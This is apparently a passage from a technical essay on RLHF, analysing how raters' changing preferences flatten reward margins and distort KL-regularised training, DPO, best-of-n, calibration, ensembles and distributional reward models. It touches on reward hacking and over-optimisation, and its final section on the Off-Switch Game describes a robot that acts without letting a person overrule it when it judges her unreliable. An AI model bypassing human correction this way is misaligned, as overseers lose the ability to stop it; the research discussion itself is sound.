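The KL divergence between two distributions is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. So only π* maximizes the objective, and any other model scores lower by λ times its KL divergence from π*.

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/λ) as the evidence. A flattened reward is then weak evidence, so the trained model stays close to the prior.

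For a pair of responses, Z cancels. As Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write it, the log-odds between the two responses shift by the reward margin divided by λ:

ln(π*(A)/π*(B)) = ln(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + [r(A) − r(B)]/λ

Suppose the reference policy gives the long and the short answer equally often, and λ is 0.5. A margin of 2 adds 4 to the log-odds of the long answer, so the trained model gives it 98% of the time. The pooled margin of 0.99 adds only 1.97, so the trained model gives the long answer 88% of the time.

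If drift multiplies every margin by the same factor κ, the exponent becomes κr/λ, or r/(λ/κ). Training on the flattened reward with coefficient λ therefore has the same optimum as training on the original reward with coefficient λ/κ. In the example, κ is 0.49, so using a λ of 0.5 on the flattened reward gives the same optimum as using a λ of about 1 on the original.

Scaling every margin by a single factor usually only approximates the effect of pooling, even for a rater who reverses every preference she has. If she does so for the last fifth of her labels, pooling multiplies very small margins by 0.6, a margin of 2 by 0.49 and a margin of 4 by 0.33. The pooled win rates still rank the responses in the original order.

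### Harm or protection

Whether the flattening hurts the rater depends on which of her labels are old. Suppose she first preferred the short answer, changed her mind after 20% of her labels, and now prefers the long answer by 2. With λ at 0.5, the best model for her would give the long answer 98% of the time, while a model trained on the pooled reward would give it 88% of the time. The loss is modest, since the second model still gets about 90% of the available improvement over the reference policy on the penalised objective.

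If the 20% are her newest labels, she now prefers the short answer by 2, and the best model would give it 98% of the time. The model trained on the pooled reward gives it 12% of the time. Training on only the first 80% of her labels would have lowered that to 2%, so flattening limited the damage. But the untrained reference policy, which gave the short answer half the time, would have suited her better than either model.

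Whichever preference she held first, the pooled labels and the trained model are the same. Compared with a margin of 2, the flattened margin moves about 10% of responses from the long answer to the short one. This lowers her average reward by 0.21 if she now prefers the long answer and raises it by 0.21 if she now prefers the short one. For a steady rater whose margin really was 0.99, giving the long answer 88% of the time would be optimal under the objective.

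A developer might know that the rater's preference had reversed once but not in which direction. If both directions were equally likely, averaging the two possible current rewards would give a tie, and the best model would be the reference policy. The pooled reward instead favors whichever preference supplied more labels.

When developers add batches to an existing pool, the newest labels are usually a minority of it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues updated their reward models and language models roughly weekly and mixed each new batch of comparisons with the old ones. If the pool held ten equal weekly batches and raters changed their minds in the last week, a tenth of the labels would reflect the change.

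Bai and colleagues' final reward model picked the same response as the rater on 74% of test pairs from their original models, 70% of pairs in which an earlier reward model had filtered the responses, and 67% of pairs from the weekly-updated models. They attribute the fall to harder comparisons, since the later pairs contained better responses. Agreement would also fall in this order if raters' preferences had changed and a reward model fit to the pooled data had lagged behind them.

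### The same KL budget gives the same model

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes much of the research on RLHF training as working out how to spend a "KL budget". If the developer fixes that budget instead of λ, a uniform κ does not affect the optimal policy.

Let V be the variance of the reward across responses drawn from the reference policy. When training changes the model only slightly, it multiplies the probability of each response by about 1 + (r − r̄)/λ, where r̄ is the average reward under the reference policy. The average reward then rises by about V/λ. The KL divergence is about half the average squared relative change, or V/(2λ²). Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) derive expansions of this kind for image and text generators in *Steered Not Stirred*.

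Suppose the developer trains on κr. In the rater's own units, the gain is about κV/λ and the KL divergence about κ²V/(2λ²). Solving the second expression for κ/λ and substituting it into the first gives

gain ≈ √(2V × KL)

and κ has disappeared. The approximation is reasonable for gentle training. With two equally likely responses 2 apart, V is 1, and a λ of 2 gives a predicted gain of 0.50 and an exact one of 0.46. With a λ of 0.5 it fails, predicting a gain of 2 when the largest possible gain is 1.

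*BRAT* (2026) gives exact versions, which replace V with the reward variance at each stage as the model moves from the reference policy to π*. The cancellation is also exact, because a flattened reward with coefficient λ gives the same model as the original reward with λ/κ. Sweeping λ through all its values therefore produces the same family of models from either reward, and both rewards give the same model at any given KL budget. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) proves that no other distribution reaches the same average reward as one of these models with a smaller KL divergence.

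### Five ways of training on the same reward

The share of long answers after training depends on how the developer uses the reward. The figures below assume a 50/50 reference policy and training that reaches its optimum.

| Training set-up | Long answer ahead by 2 | Long answer ahead by 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| λ fixed at 0.5 | 98% | 88% |
| λ adjusted until the KL divergence is 0.60 (in natural-log units) | 98% | 98% |
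| Rewards rescaled to a variance of 1, then λ = 0.5 | 98% | 98% |
| Direct preference optimisation, λ = 0.5 | 98% | 88% |
| Best of six samples | 98% | 98% |

Where the last column is 98%, the set-up has undone the flattening. It has also removed the protection that flattening provided, so a rater who had since switched to preferring the short answer would see it 2% of the time instead of 12%.

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source implementations of PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, standardise each reward by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in a calibration set. If the software subtracts the KL penalty afterwards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels most of a uniform shrinkage factor κ. Some may remain, because the standard deviation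 also includes arbitrary differences between prompts, which drift needn't shrink. These differences arise because comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine how high one prompt's scores sit relative to another's.

*REINFORCE++* (2025) subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before dividing the result by its standard deviation across the batch. Because of this order, the division scales the reward and the penalty equally, so the effective coefficient is still λ/κ.

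GRPO, another widely used algorithm, standardises rewards among a group of answers to the same prompt. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) analyses the effect on questions with a right answer, where the reward is 1 or 0 and the model succeeds with probability p. With raw rewards, the KL divergence between the reference policy and the optimum is about p(1 − p)/(2λ²). After GRPO's standardisation it is about 1/(2λ²), whatever p is. The paper presents this as a benefit because it lets the algorithm learn equally well from questions of different difficulty.

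Standardising rewards within each prompt is risky when the rater's preferences drift. Suppose she had reversed after 51% of her labels instead of 80%. The pooled margin would be 0.03, about half the standard error from 1,000 labels, so its sign would be little better than a guess. Standardising raises that margin to 2, as it would any other margin between two equally common answers, and the trained model gives one answer 98% of the time. The prompts on which the rater's preferences changed most can then affect the model as much as those on which they stayed the same.

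**Direct preference optimisation.** DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model until its own probabilities predict the labels. The predicted chance that the rater picks A is σ(λ[δ − δ_ref]), where δ and δ_ref are the log-odds of A against B in the trained model and in the reference policy. With a pooled win rate of 0.73, the best fit has λ(δ − δ_ref) equal to 0.99. The long answer therefore gets 88%, as it does with a reward model and a fixed λ. With DPO, however, the developer has no separate reward to rescale afterwards.

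This result assumes many labels on each pair. With only one label per pair, a flexible model can fit every label separately and push the implied margins towards infinity, a tendency that Yang and colleagues report from earlier work on DPO.

Yang and colleagues also show that a trained model can end up favouring the response that raters disliked, if the reference policy favoured it strongly enough. They argue that DPO's derivation breaks down in that case. Flattening the reward makes this more common. With λ at 0.5 and a margin of 2, the long answer overtakes the short one unless the reference policy gave it less than 2% probability. With a margin of 0.99, that threshold is 12%.

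**Best-of-n.** The developer leaves the language model unchanged, draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Only the ranking matters, so compressing the rewards has no effect if it preserves their order. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses this distinction between ranking and scale to explain why reward training works better in practice than theory predicts. Assuming one fixed true reward and a clear gap between the best response and the rest, the paper proves that the chance of misidentifying the best response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Recovering the whole distribution π* is slower because it also requires the right scale.

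Flattening can still hurt best-of-n when labels are scarce, because the sign of a smaller margin is easier to get wrong. If the long answer's win rate is 0.73, it fails to win a majority of ten labels 11% of the time. At a steady rater's win rate of 0.88, that happens 0.4% of the time.

### Uneven compression does not cancel

When drift shrinks some margins more than others, the pooled reward r̂ points in a different direction from the rater's current reward r. For small changes, the gain in r is about Cov(r, r̂)/λ, where Cov is the covariance across the reference policy's responses. The KL divergence is about Var(r̂)/(2λ²). At a fixed KL budget,

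gain ≈ ρ√(2V × KL)

where ρ is the correlation between the pooled reward and the current one. Uniform compression leaves ρ at 1. The rater whose priorities turned 90°, from background to tone, has a pooled reward halfway between the two, and its correlation with her current reward is 0.71. No choice of λ recovers the other 29% of the gain.

Rescaling her pooled reward to the length of her true reward can leave the trained model further from the ideal one. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) shows that if the true reward r and the approximate reward r̂ are normally distributed, training on r̂ leaves a fraction Var(r − r̂)/Var(r) of the original KL distance to the ideal model. The noisy version of this rater had a true reward of length 2 and a pooled reward of length 1.06. Training on the pooled reward leaves 53% of the distance, but rescaling it to length 2 leaves 59%. Because the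 pooled reward is 45° off, its best length is 1.41, which leaves 50%. Some flattening therefore helps when a reward points in the wrong direction, although pooling shrinks this one slightly too far.

With more severe drift, training past a certain point does harm. The rater with three answers now values A at 1.5, B at 4 and C at zero, but if the developer compares A and B only with C, the pooled reward gives them 1.5, 0.51 and zero. The correlation is 0.20. Starting from a reference policy that gives each answer a third of the time, training produces these models:

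| Reward and coefficient | A | B | C | Average current reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.83 |
| Pooled, λ = 1.7 | 51% | 28% | 21% | 1.89 |
| Pooled, λ = 1 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 1.87 |
| Pooled, λ = 0.39 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 1.65 |
| Current, λ = 1 | 7% | 91% | 2% | 3.75 |

As λ decreases, training on the pooled reward at first helps her slightly, because A and B are both better than C. The benefit peaks at a λ of about 1.7, and below about 0.75 she would be better off with the reference policy. A developer with a KL budget would reach the λ of 0.39, because it produces the same KL divergence as training on her current reward with a λ of 1. A developer who left λ at 1 would get a model she slightly prefers to the reference policy.

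Researchers call this rise and fall over-optimisation because the reward model's score keeps climbing while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a related reversal, in which the direction training shifts the model can flip as the KL penalty weakens and a few rare responses with extremely high scores come to dominate. With the drifting rater, quality can fall without any extreme scores.

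### What experiments on λ and reward scale have found

The effective coefficient λ/κ and the cancellation at a fixed KL budget are both derived on the assumption that training reaches its optimum. The experiments on λ can test that assumption but not the effect of drift, because they used ordinary preference data and did not vary when the raters gave their labels.

Bai and colleagues used the raw reward score with a λ of 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was under 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary. Doubling such a small coefficient would hardly matter, and training length was probably the main limit on how far their models moved from the starting policy. They saw no good reason to use the raw score as the reward, except that earlier work had done so.

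They found that reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL for much of training, and explained this with the same kind of small-change argument as above. If the reward is uniformly flattened, the reward model's scores plotted against √KL should still form a straight line, but one κ times as steep. Careless raters would also flatten the line. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that √KL sets an upper limit on the gain in reward if extreme rewards are rare enough under the reference policy.

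*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) replaced that limit with an exact formula. The gain at the optimum is λ times the sum of the KL divergences between the reference policy and the trained model in both directions. It can be estimated before training from the reference policy's responses and their scores, usually with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. The paper compared real algorithms against this optimal gain on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter model and safety training with a seven-billion-parameter one.

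Best-of-n came close to the limit at every KL divergence measured, with n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of the gain, even after extensive tuning. So the usual algorithms don't reach the model that the formula for π* describes, and λ/κ is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests more directly whether equivalent coefficients give equivalent results. One procedure trains in rounds and uses each round's model as the reference policy for the next. The other keeps the original reference policy and lowers λ to λ/2 in the second round, λ/3 in the third, and so on. If every round reached its optimum, both procedures would produce the same models. The falling λ clearly beat a fixed one but did not match resetting the reference. The paper's explanation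 is that, after a reset, the penalty keeps the model near the good region found in the previous round, which a smaller λ doesn't do.

Run-to-run noise could also hide a moderate κ. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, varied λ for PPO and for an algorithm of their own, on summarisation and dialogue. The two algorithms had similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, but the curves went up and down, which the researchers take as a sign of considerable statistical noise. Each run took only about five hours on four processors. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) also varied λ, on three datasets, and reports higher reward at lower KL divergence when the penalty pulls towards a blend of the current and initial models. But it measures its own method's KL divergence against that blend, so its KL figures aren't directly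 comparable with those of other methods.

Models at similar KL divergences can also have different outcomes. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting point without immediate collapse, while one with 2.8 billion parameters was severely over-optimised at similar distances. A KL budget that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

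Mukobi and colleagues found that a KL penalty led to somewhat lower reward but much less reward hacking, which they measured by how similar a model's outputs had become. If a flattened reward acts like a larger λ, it should have the same effect. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent projects have trained without any KL penalty. As λ approaches zero, π* concentrates on the top-scoring response however small its lead, so a flattened reward no longer restrains the policy. The same paper adds that a tighter KL limit only shrinks the region searched for the responses that a wrong reward scores highest.

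Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from an imperfect reward depends on the size of its errors and on 1/λ. They also prove that averaging many reward models removes the loss if the models' errors average to zero. They leave systematic errors to future work. Drift breaks the zero-average condition, because reward models fitted to the same pooled labels all inherit the same bias.

A common check for over-optimisation has the same weakness. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a language model against one and scored it with the other. The two scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples, after which the score from the reward model used in training was higher. They caution that both reward models may share failures. If the raters' preferences drifted and the split was random, both halves would contain the same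 mixture of old and new labels, and both reward models could give a high score to a response that the raters no longer wanted.

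## What flattened margins do to confidence in the reward model

Developers also need to know how much to trust a reward model's scores. They can look at the probability the model predicts for a choice, the uncertainty in its fitted scores, or the range of values that a distributional reward model gives to a response. Some systems estimate β and use it to measure the rater's reliability. Drift distorts each of these four measures differently.

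### Predicted probabilities

In the running example, where the rater's preference reverses after 80% of her labels, the pooled model predicts that she picks the long answer, A, 73% of the time.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, measures it with the expected calibration error. To compute this error, the researcher groups the predictions into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the share of comparisons with the predicted outcome, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. In the running example, the error depends on which labels the developer holds back for testing.

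| Fitted to | Tested on | Predicted share for A | Observed share for A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% of labels | The other 20% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Random 80% of labels | Held-out labels from before the reversal | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Random 80% of labels | Held-out labels from after the reversal | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| First 80% of labels | Last 20% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

A random split gives the test set the same mixture of old and new preferences as the training set. The model passes that test perfectly, although its prediction was wrong on every date. A steady rater with a margin of 0.99 would also produce the first row, but all her gaps would be zero.

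*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) makes the same distinction between domains. It trains reward models on one source of preferences and tests them on held-out comparisons from that source and on comparisons from unseen sources. The first test shows only whether a model has learned its training source. A random split of a year's labels is the same kind of test, with the year as the source.

The gap in a dated split is smaller if the change happened long ago. If the rater had reversed her preference after the first 20% of her labels, a model fitted to the first 80% would predict 0.31 for A in the last 20%, against an observed 0.12, because three-quarters of its training labels would already reflect the new preference.

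Averaging within bins can also hide a change. Suppose the model predicts a 0.73 probability that the rater will pick the long answer, both for factual questions and for essay requests. In the latest labels, the rater picks the long answer for 56% of factual questions and 90% of essay requests. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the observed share in that bin is 73% and the calibration error is zero. The developer would have to check each kind separately to see the change.

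A large gap doesn't prove drift either. The newer comparisons may be harder, as Bai and colleagues concluded about theirs, or the reward model may misjudge the newer responses. Including some old pairs in the newest batch would help separate drift from these explanations, because the responses in those pairs haven't changed.

Changing the loss function doesn't help. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a label records a 51% preference and a 99% preference identically, and they recommend the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If A's pooled win rate is p̄ and the model predicts q, the average Brier score is

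p̄(1 − q)² + (1 − p̄)q²

This is smallest when q = p̄, so the best prediction is still 0.73. Asking raters how sure they are would help more. The rater in the example would report about 88% confidence in A early on and 88% confidence in B later, and would almost never report 73%. Averaging those reports gives 0.73 again, but the developer could see from the individual reports that the rater hadn't found the choice difficult.

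A reward model's size can also push its predictions toward 0.5. In *RewardUQ*'s experiments, the smaller models' predictions clustered around 0.5, and their predictions farther from 0.5 were slightly overconfident. A developer comparing margins from different years should therefore use reward models of the same size.

### Uncertainty about the fitted scores

With 1,000 labels on the pair, the fitted margin is 0.99 with a standard error of 0.07, so the usual 95% interval is 0.85 to 1.13. The rater's actual margins, +2 and −2, are 14 and 42 standard errors from the fitted value.

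More labels make this worse. With ten labels, the standard error would be 0.71 and the interval would include +2. With 10,000, the standard error would be 0.02 and +2 would be 45 standard errors away. The interval measures how much the estimate would vary between samples from the same pool, and the pool's log-odds are 0.99.

Drift even narrows the confidence interval around the estimated margin. For a steady rater with a margin of 2, 1,000 labels give a standard error of 0.10. Labels give less information about the log-odds when the choice is lopsided, because one outcome is rare. Drift pulls the win rate towards one half, so the standard error shrinks, though it becomes larger relative to the estimated margin.

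*RewardUQ* describes two common ways to estimate this uncertainty for a neural reward model. The Bayesian method treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. The uncertainty in a score then depends on a matrix that sums the outer products of the feature differences between the two responses in each comparison. In the full version, each comparison has a weight that is largest when the model's scores for the two responses are close. To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting these comparison weights. The matrix then doesn't depend on the labels, so for the same comparisons, a thousand unanimous labels and a thousand evenly split ones give the same uncertainty.

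The other method is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained from different random starting points and sometimes on different resamples of the data. The spread of their scores serves as the uncertainty estimate. Models fitted to random resamples of the drifting rater's labels would differ in their margins by about 0.07, the standard error. If the developer instead fitted ten models to ten successive tenths of the labels, eight would score A higher by about 2 and two would score B higher by about 2. The standard deviation of their margins would be about 1.7. An ensemble can therefore detect drift only if its members are trained on labels from different dates.

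Researchers already knew that ensembles can agree on a mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward training can push a language model towards responses unlike any in the data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. Measuring distance from the training data could flag such responses, but not the drifting pair, which is the best-documented pair in the data.

Some developers use ensemble uncertainty to choose which comparisons to buy next. The ensemble's members agree on a pair with a thousand labels, so this method would never select that pair again. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found no significant improvement from choosing human comparisons this way, even without drift. On synthetic data, its uncertainty estimates predicted the model's errors moderately well, and larger ensembles did better.

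A posterior covers only the explanations that its model allows. Under a Bayesian model that allowed for one reversal, the undated labels would fit both a steady margin of 0.99 and a switch between +2 and −2, and the uncertainty would stay wide no matter how many labels arrived. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* similarly argues that neither a prior, nor a larger reward model, nor more labels of the same kind can separate raters' attention from reward.

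### Penalising uncertain rewards

Developers can lower the reward of responses whose scores are uncertain, so that training doesn't exploit the reward model's errors. Hahami and colleagues derive a formula for this. They imagine an adversary who picks the distribution of rewards least favourable to a response and pays a cost, measured by KL divergence, for moving away from the estimated one. If the adversary's cost has the same coefficient λ as the KL penalty in training, the adjusted reward is

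r̃ = −λ ln E[e^(−r/λ)]

E is the average over the estimated distribution of the reward r. The formula approaches the ordinary average as λ grows large and the worst case as λ nears zero. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², the formula becomes μ − s²/(2λ).

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, eight that score a suspect response highly and two that score it low. Fitting one model to each tenth of the running example's labels would give the same 8–2 split. Comparisons determine only the gap between two scores, so the result depends on where the developer puts the zero point. For this reason, *RewardUQ* treats centring the rewards around zero as crucial. The adjusted leads below place A and B symmetrically around zero and use a λ of 0.5.

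| Reward models fitted to | Lead of A, exact formula | Lead of A, normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Random resamples of the pooled labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Successive tenths of the labels | 0.66 | 1.2 |

The pooled ensemble has almost no uncertainty to penalise. The dated ensemble has much more, and penalising it with the exact formula cuts A's lead, which lowers the trained model's share of long answers from 88% to 79%. The normal version, which Hahami and colleagues recommend for small ensembles, doesn't help here. A's and B's scores have the same variance, so the deductions cancel and the average lead stays at 1.2.

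Neither version favours B, which the rater now prefers, because eight of the ten models represent her old preference. Hahami and colleagues warn that the adjustment is only as informative as the distribution behind it. A dated ensemble improves that distribution, but the formula still treats the ten models as equally likely guesses about one fixed reward.

### Tests with changing preferences

Few recent tests of reward models include changing preferences, and none appears to check the accuracy of a model's uncertainty estimates by label date. *RewardUQ* trains on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tests on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. In the cases it examines closely, calibration error is below 0.1 and the error of the confidence bounds is below 0.01. Since it doesn't sort the comparisons by date, these figures would not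 reveal drift.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) comes closest. Its reward model adapts to a set of example comparisons supplied with each prompt. The researchers reverse the preference in a fraction of the examples, from none to all in steps of a tenth, and check whether the model follows the reversed preference on the same fraction of new pairs, as a perfectly calibrated model would.

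That is the right answer when the fraction reflects a lasting mixture of views. If a rater changed her mind after 80% of her labels, the model should follow her new preference on all the pairs. The test doesn't use the order of the examples, so a perfect score would mean the model pools them faithfully.

*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tests noise and drift in separate conditions, using software agents that learn 50 simulated users' preferences over 500 rounds. One condition flips each piece of feedback with a probability of 20%, and another replaces every user's preferences at round 250. The change in preferences separated agents that kept exploring from agents that relied on what they had memorised. The experiment measures how well the agents choose, but not whether they become less certain when users' preferences change.

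*PEARL* (Prediction Error-Adaptive Regularized Learning, 2026) simulates users whose preferences shift quickly over three training epochs and then settle. It argues that real preferences usually stabilise after a period of change. Its method explored more during the change and, by the tenth epoch, had earned 3.6 points more reward than a greedy method, averaged over 20 runs. Because the simulation assumes that preferences settle, it provides little evidence about raters whose preferences keep changing.

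*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves why feedback after each action matters. Suppose the right action switches once, in a randomly chosen round out of T. An agent that never uses feedback on its actions can't know when the switch happened. Its best plan is to take the old action for the first half of the rounds and the new one for the second half, which produces about T/4 mistakes on average. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes at most a fixed number of mistakes per switch, however large T is.

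The second result assumes that a single correction shows the right action. A noisy rater's corrections are less decisive, but a few are enough to detect a change if the developer looks at them separately from the earlier labels. After 800 labels from the running example's first period, the fitted margin is 2.0. If the rater hadn't changed, the next five labels would all favor B only about once in 42,000 tries. Pooling those five labels with the first 800 lowers the margin only to 1.95 and leaves its standard error at 0.11.

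### Spread in distributional reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of values instead of one. The range represents the effect of hidden context. In one of their examples, what a rater likes varies with the weekday or the month, and the model never receives the date.

An ordinary reward model can't show this range, because it ranks responses only by their Borda count, or average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof, which assumes that every pair is compared equally often, is short. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins, added over all its opponents, equal its observed wins. Suppose A wins more often than B overall but the fit scores it no higher. Then A's predicted chance of winning would be no better than B's against every other response, and at most one half against B.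 A's predicted total couldn't exceed B's, which contradicts the observed totals. (The proof also covers fits with a penalty on large scores.)

Their synthetic experiment shows what the ranking leaves out. Each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth a. Options from 0.8 up are worth either 2a or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, so their average worth is also a. The coin toss could stand for the half of the year in which the rater gave the label.

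The option at 0.9 wins 90% of its comparisons when the coin favours it and 10% when it doesn't, counting ties as half a win, so its Borda count is 0.5. The option at 0.4 has the same Borda count, although its worth never changes. An ordinary reward model therefore gives the two options the same score, even though their average worths are 0.9 and 0.4. The distributional model correctly gave the options above 0.8 a much wider spread.

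Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. One divides the possible values into fixed steps and estimates a probability for each step. The other estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every response, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

The running example's win rate of 0.73 implies that the fraction inside Φ, the cumulative normal curve, is 0.61, but the mean gap could be 1 with a combined spread of 1.6, or 2 with a combined spread of 3.3. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that no number of comparisons can determine the scale on their own. It solves this by having raters also judge whether each response passes two fixed quality thresholds. Those judgements could drift too, as seems to have happened when Chatbot Arena voters increasingly called both answers bad.

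A distributional model's spread measures the variation in reward that the model's input doesn't explain. Unlike uncertainty from limited data, it doesn't shrink to zero as labels accumulate. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise it with r², the share of the variation in reward that the input does explain. This is the variance of the mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average squared spread, so rescaling all the means and spreads by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

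They tested r² on Bai and colleagues' comparisons, which raters had labelled either for helpfulness and honesty or for harmlessness. Mixing the two halves hides which criterion each rater used.

| Training labels | r², mean and spread | r², fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

With both methods, r² was lowest for the mixture, so the lower value did indicate that something was missing. But an r² of 0.53 came from the mixture under one method and from a single criterion under the other, so a developer who had only the mixed data and one r² couldn't tell that anything was wrong. Detecting the problem requires a comparison with models fitted to the separate halves, and separating them requires a record of the criterion.

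A wide spread doesn't by itself show that a rater's preferences changed over time, because disagreement among raters, instructions that people interpret differently, and mistakes also widen it. If the momentary errors of a rater with stable preferences are equally large for every response, they add the same amount to every spread. A rater whose taste for length has changed would produce wide spreads mainly for very long and very short answers. That pattern would be a reason to examine preferences about length, but raters who disagree about length would cause it too.

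*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises another ambiguity, since conflicting labels could reflect either lasting differences in preference or forced choices by raters who had no preference. Letting raters answer "no preference" would help distinguish these cases. The rater in the running example would seldom choose that option before or after her reversal, whereas a nearly indifferent rater would choose it often.

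The model also treats the values of two responses as independent draws, but drift often moves both at once. Suppose two long answers differ only in accuracy, and the rater always prefers the more accurate one by 2, while changes in her taste for length give each answer's value a spread of 2. She picks the accurate answer 88% of the time. A distributional model with those spreads would predict at most 76%, because it allows one answer to have its spring value while the other has its autumn value.

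A developer can test whether time is the missing context by repeating Siththaranjan and colleagues' comparison with dates, fitting one distributional model to the whole pool and one to each period. If r² is clearly higher within periods, something that varies with the date explains part of the spread. The cause might be a change in the mix of raters, which the developer can check by comparing the same raters over time.

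The same experiment measured how often the reward models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model trained only on helpfulness did so 52.4% of the time, one trained only on harmlessness 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. The distributional models did slightly worse than the model trained on both when they ranked responses by average score, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Using the spread to rank more cautiously, by each response's 1st percentile score, cut the rates to 20.3% for the version with a mean and spread and 13.4% for the version with fixed steps. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points for the mean-and-spread version and stayed at 66.2% for the fixed-step version.

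Caution works there because the harmful answers scored well on one criterion and badly on the other, while a refusal was never as bad. When a preference reverses completely, neither answer is a safe choice. The long answer was best for 80% of the labels and worst for 20%, and the short answer was the reverse, so both have the same 1st percentile. Caution would also preserve the influence of an opinion the rater has abandoned, since the lowest values in the range may all come from a year ago.

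### What a low β does to questions and answers

Some systems use β to decide how much a person's answer should count. In the running example, with the reward gap held at 2, the pooled labels give a β of 0.49 instead of 1. Suppose a system considers two possibilities equally likely, that A leads by 2 or that it trails by 2. If the rater picks A, the odds that A leads become 7.4 to 1 with a β of 1, but only 2.7 to 1 with a β of 0.49. Her answer provides 0.47 bits of information with a β of 1 and 0.16 bits with a β of 0.49. With the lower β, the system would ask about three times as many questions to learn the same amount, or stop asking her sooner.

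It would also choose different questions. When β is 1, asking about a pair whose gap is either +4 or −4 provides about five times as much information as asking about a pair whose gap is either +1 or −1. When β is 0.49, it provides about eleven times as much. A system that picks the most informative question would therefore avoid close calls, where a change of taste may first appear.

A system that estimates β for each rater also shifts weight to other raters when one rater's β is low. If a worker reversed her preferences, Shejole and colleagues' method would give her labels little weight or invert them, even though the newest ones describe her current preferences accurately. Bobu and colleagues' robot barely updates its objective when β is low. This is sensible when the robot's features can't explain an input, but it discards useful information when the person has changed her mind.

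### Deferring to a person who seems unreliable

An estimate of human reliability can also affect whether a machine lets people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility, but it doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to her. Switching off gives her zero utility.

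If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, because she blocks the action only when it would harm her. If she makes Boltzmann errors, she allows an action worth U with probability p = σ(βU). (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define β as the reciprocal of the coefficient used here.) When the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance s², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

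βs² × E[p(1 − p)] − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term favors waiting when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions track the value of the action. The second is the expected loss from waiting if her interventions were random. Suppose the robot expects the action to be worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the person always decided correctly, waiting would gain 0.14. Earlier, fitting β with the reward length fixed at 1 gave 2 for a steady rater and 1.06 for an equally careful rater whose priorities had turned 90°. Waiting gains 0.06 when β is 2 but loses 0.06 when β is 1.06, so with the lower estimate the robot would act without asking.

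Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car as an example of a person who shouldn't have the final say. They show that a robot that is certain of a person's preferences should defer to her only if she never makes mistakes. They advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. When preferences drift, pooling makes the robot too certain about the reward and makes the person look less rational than she is.

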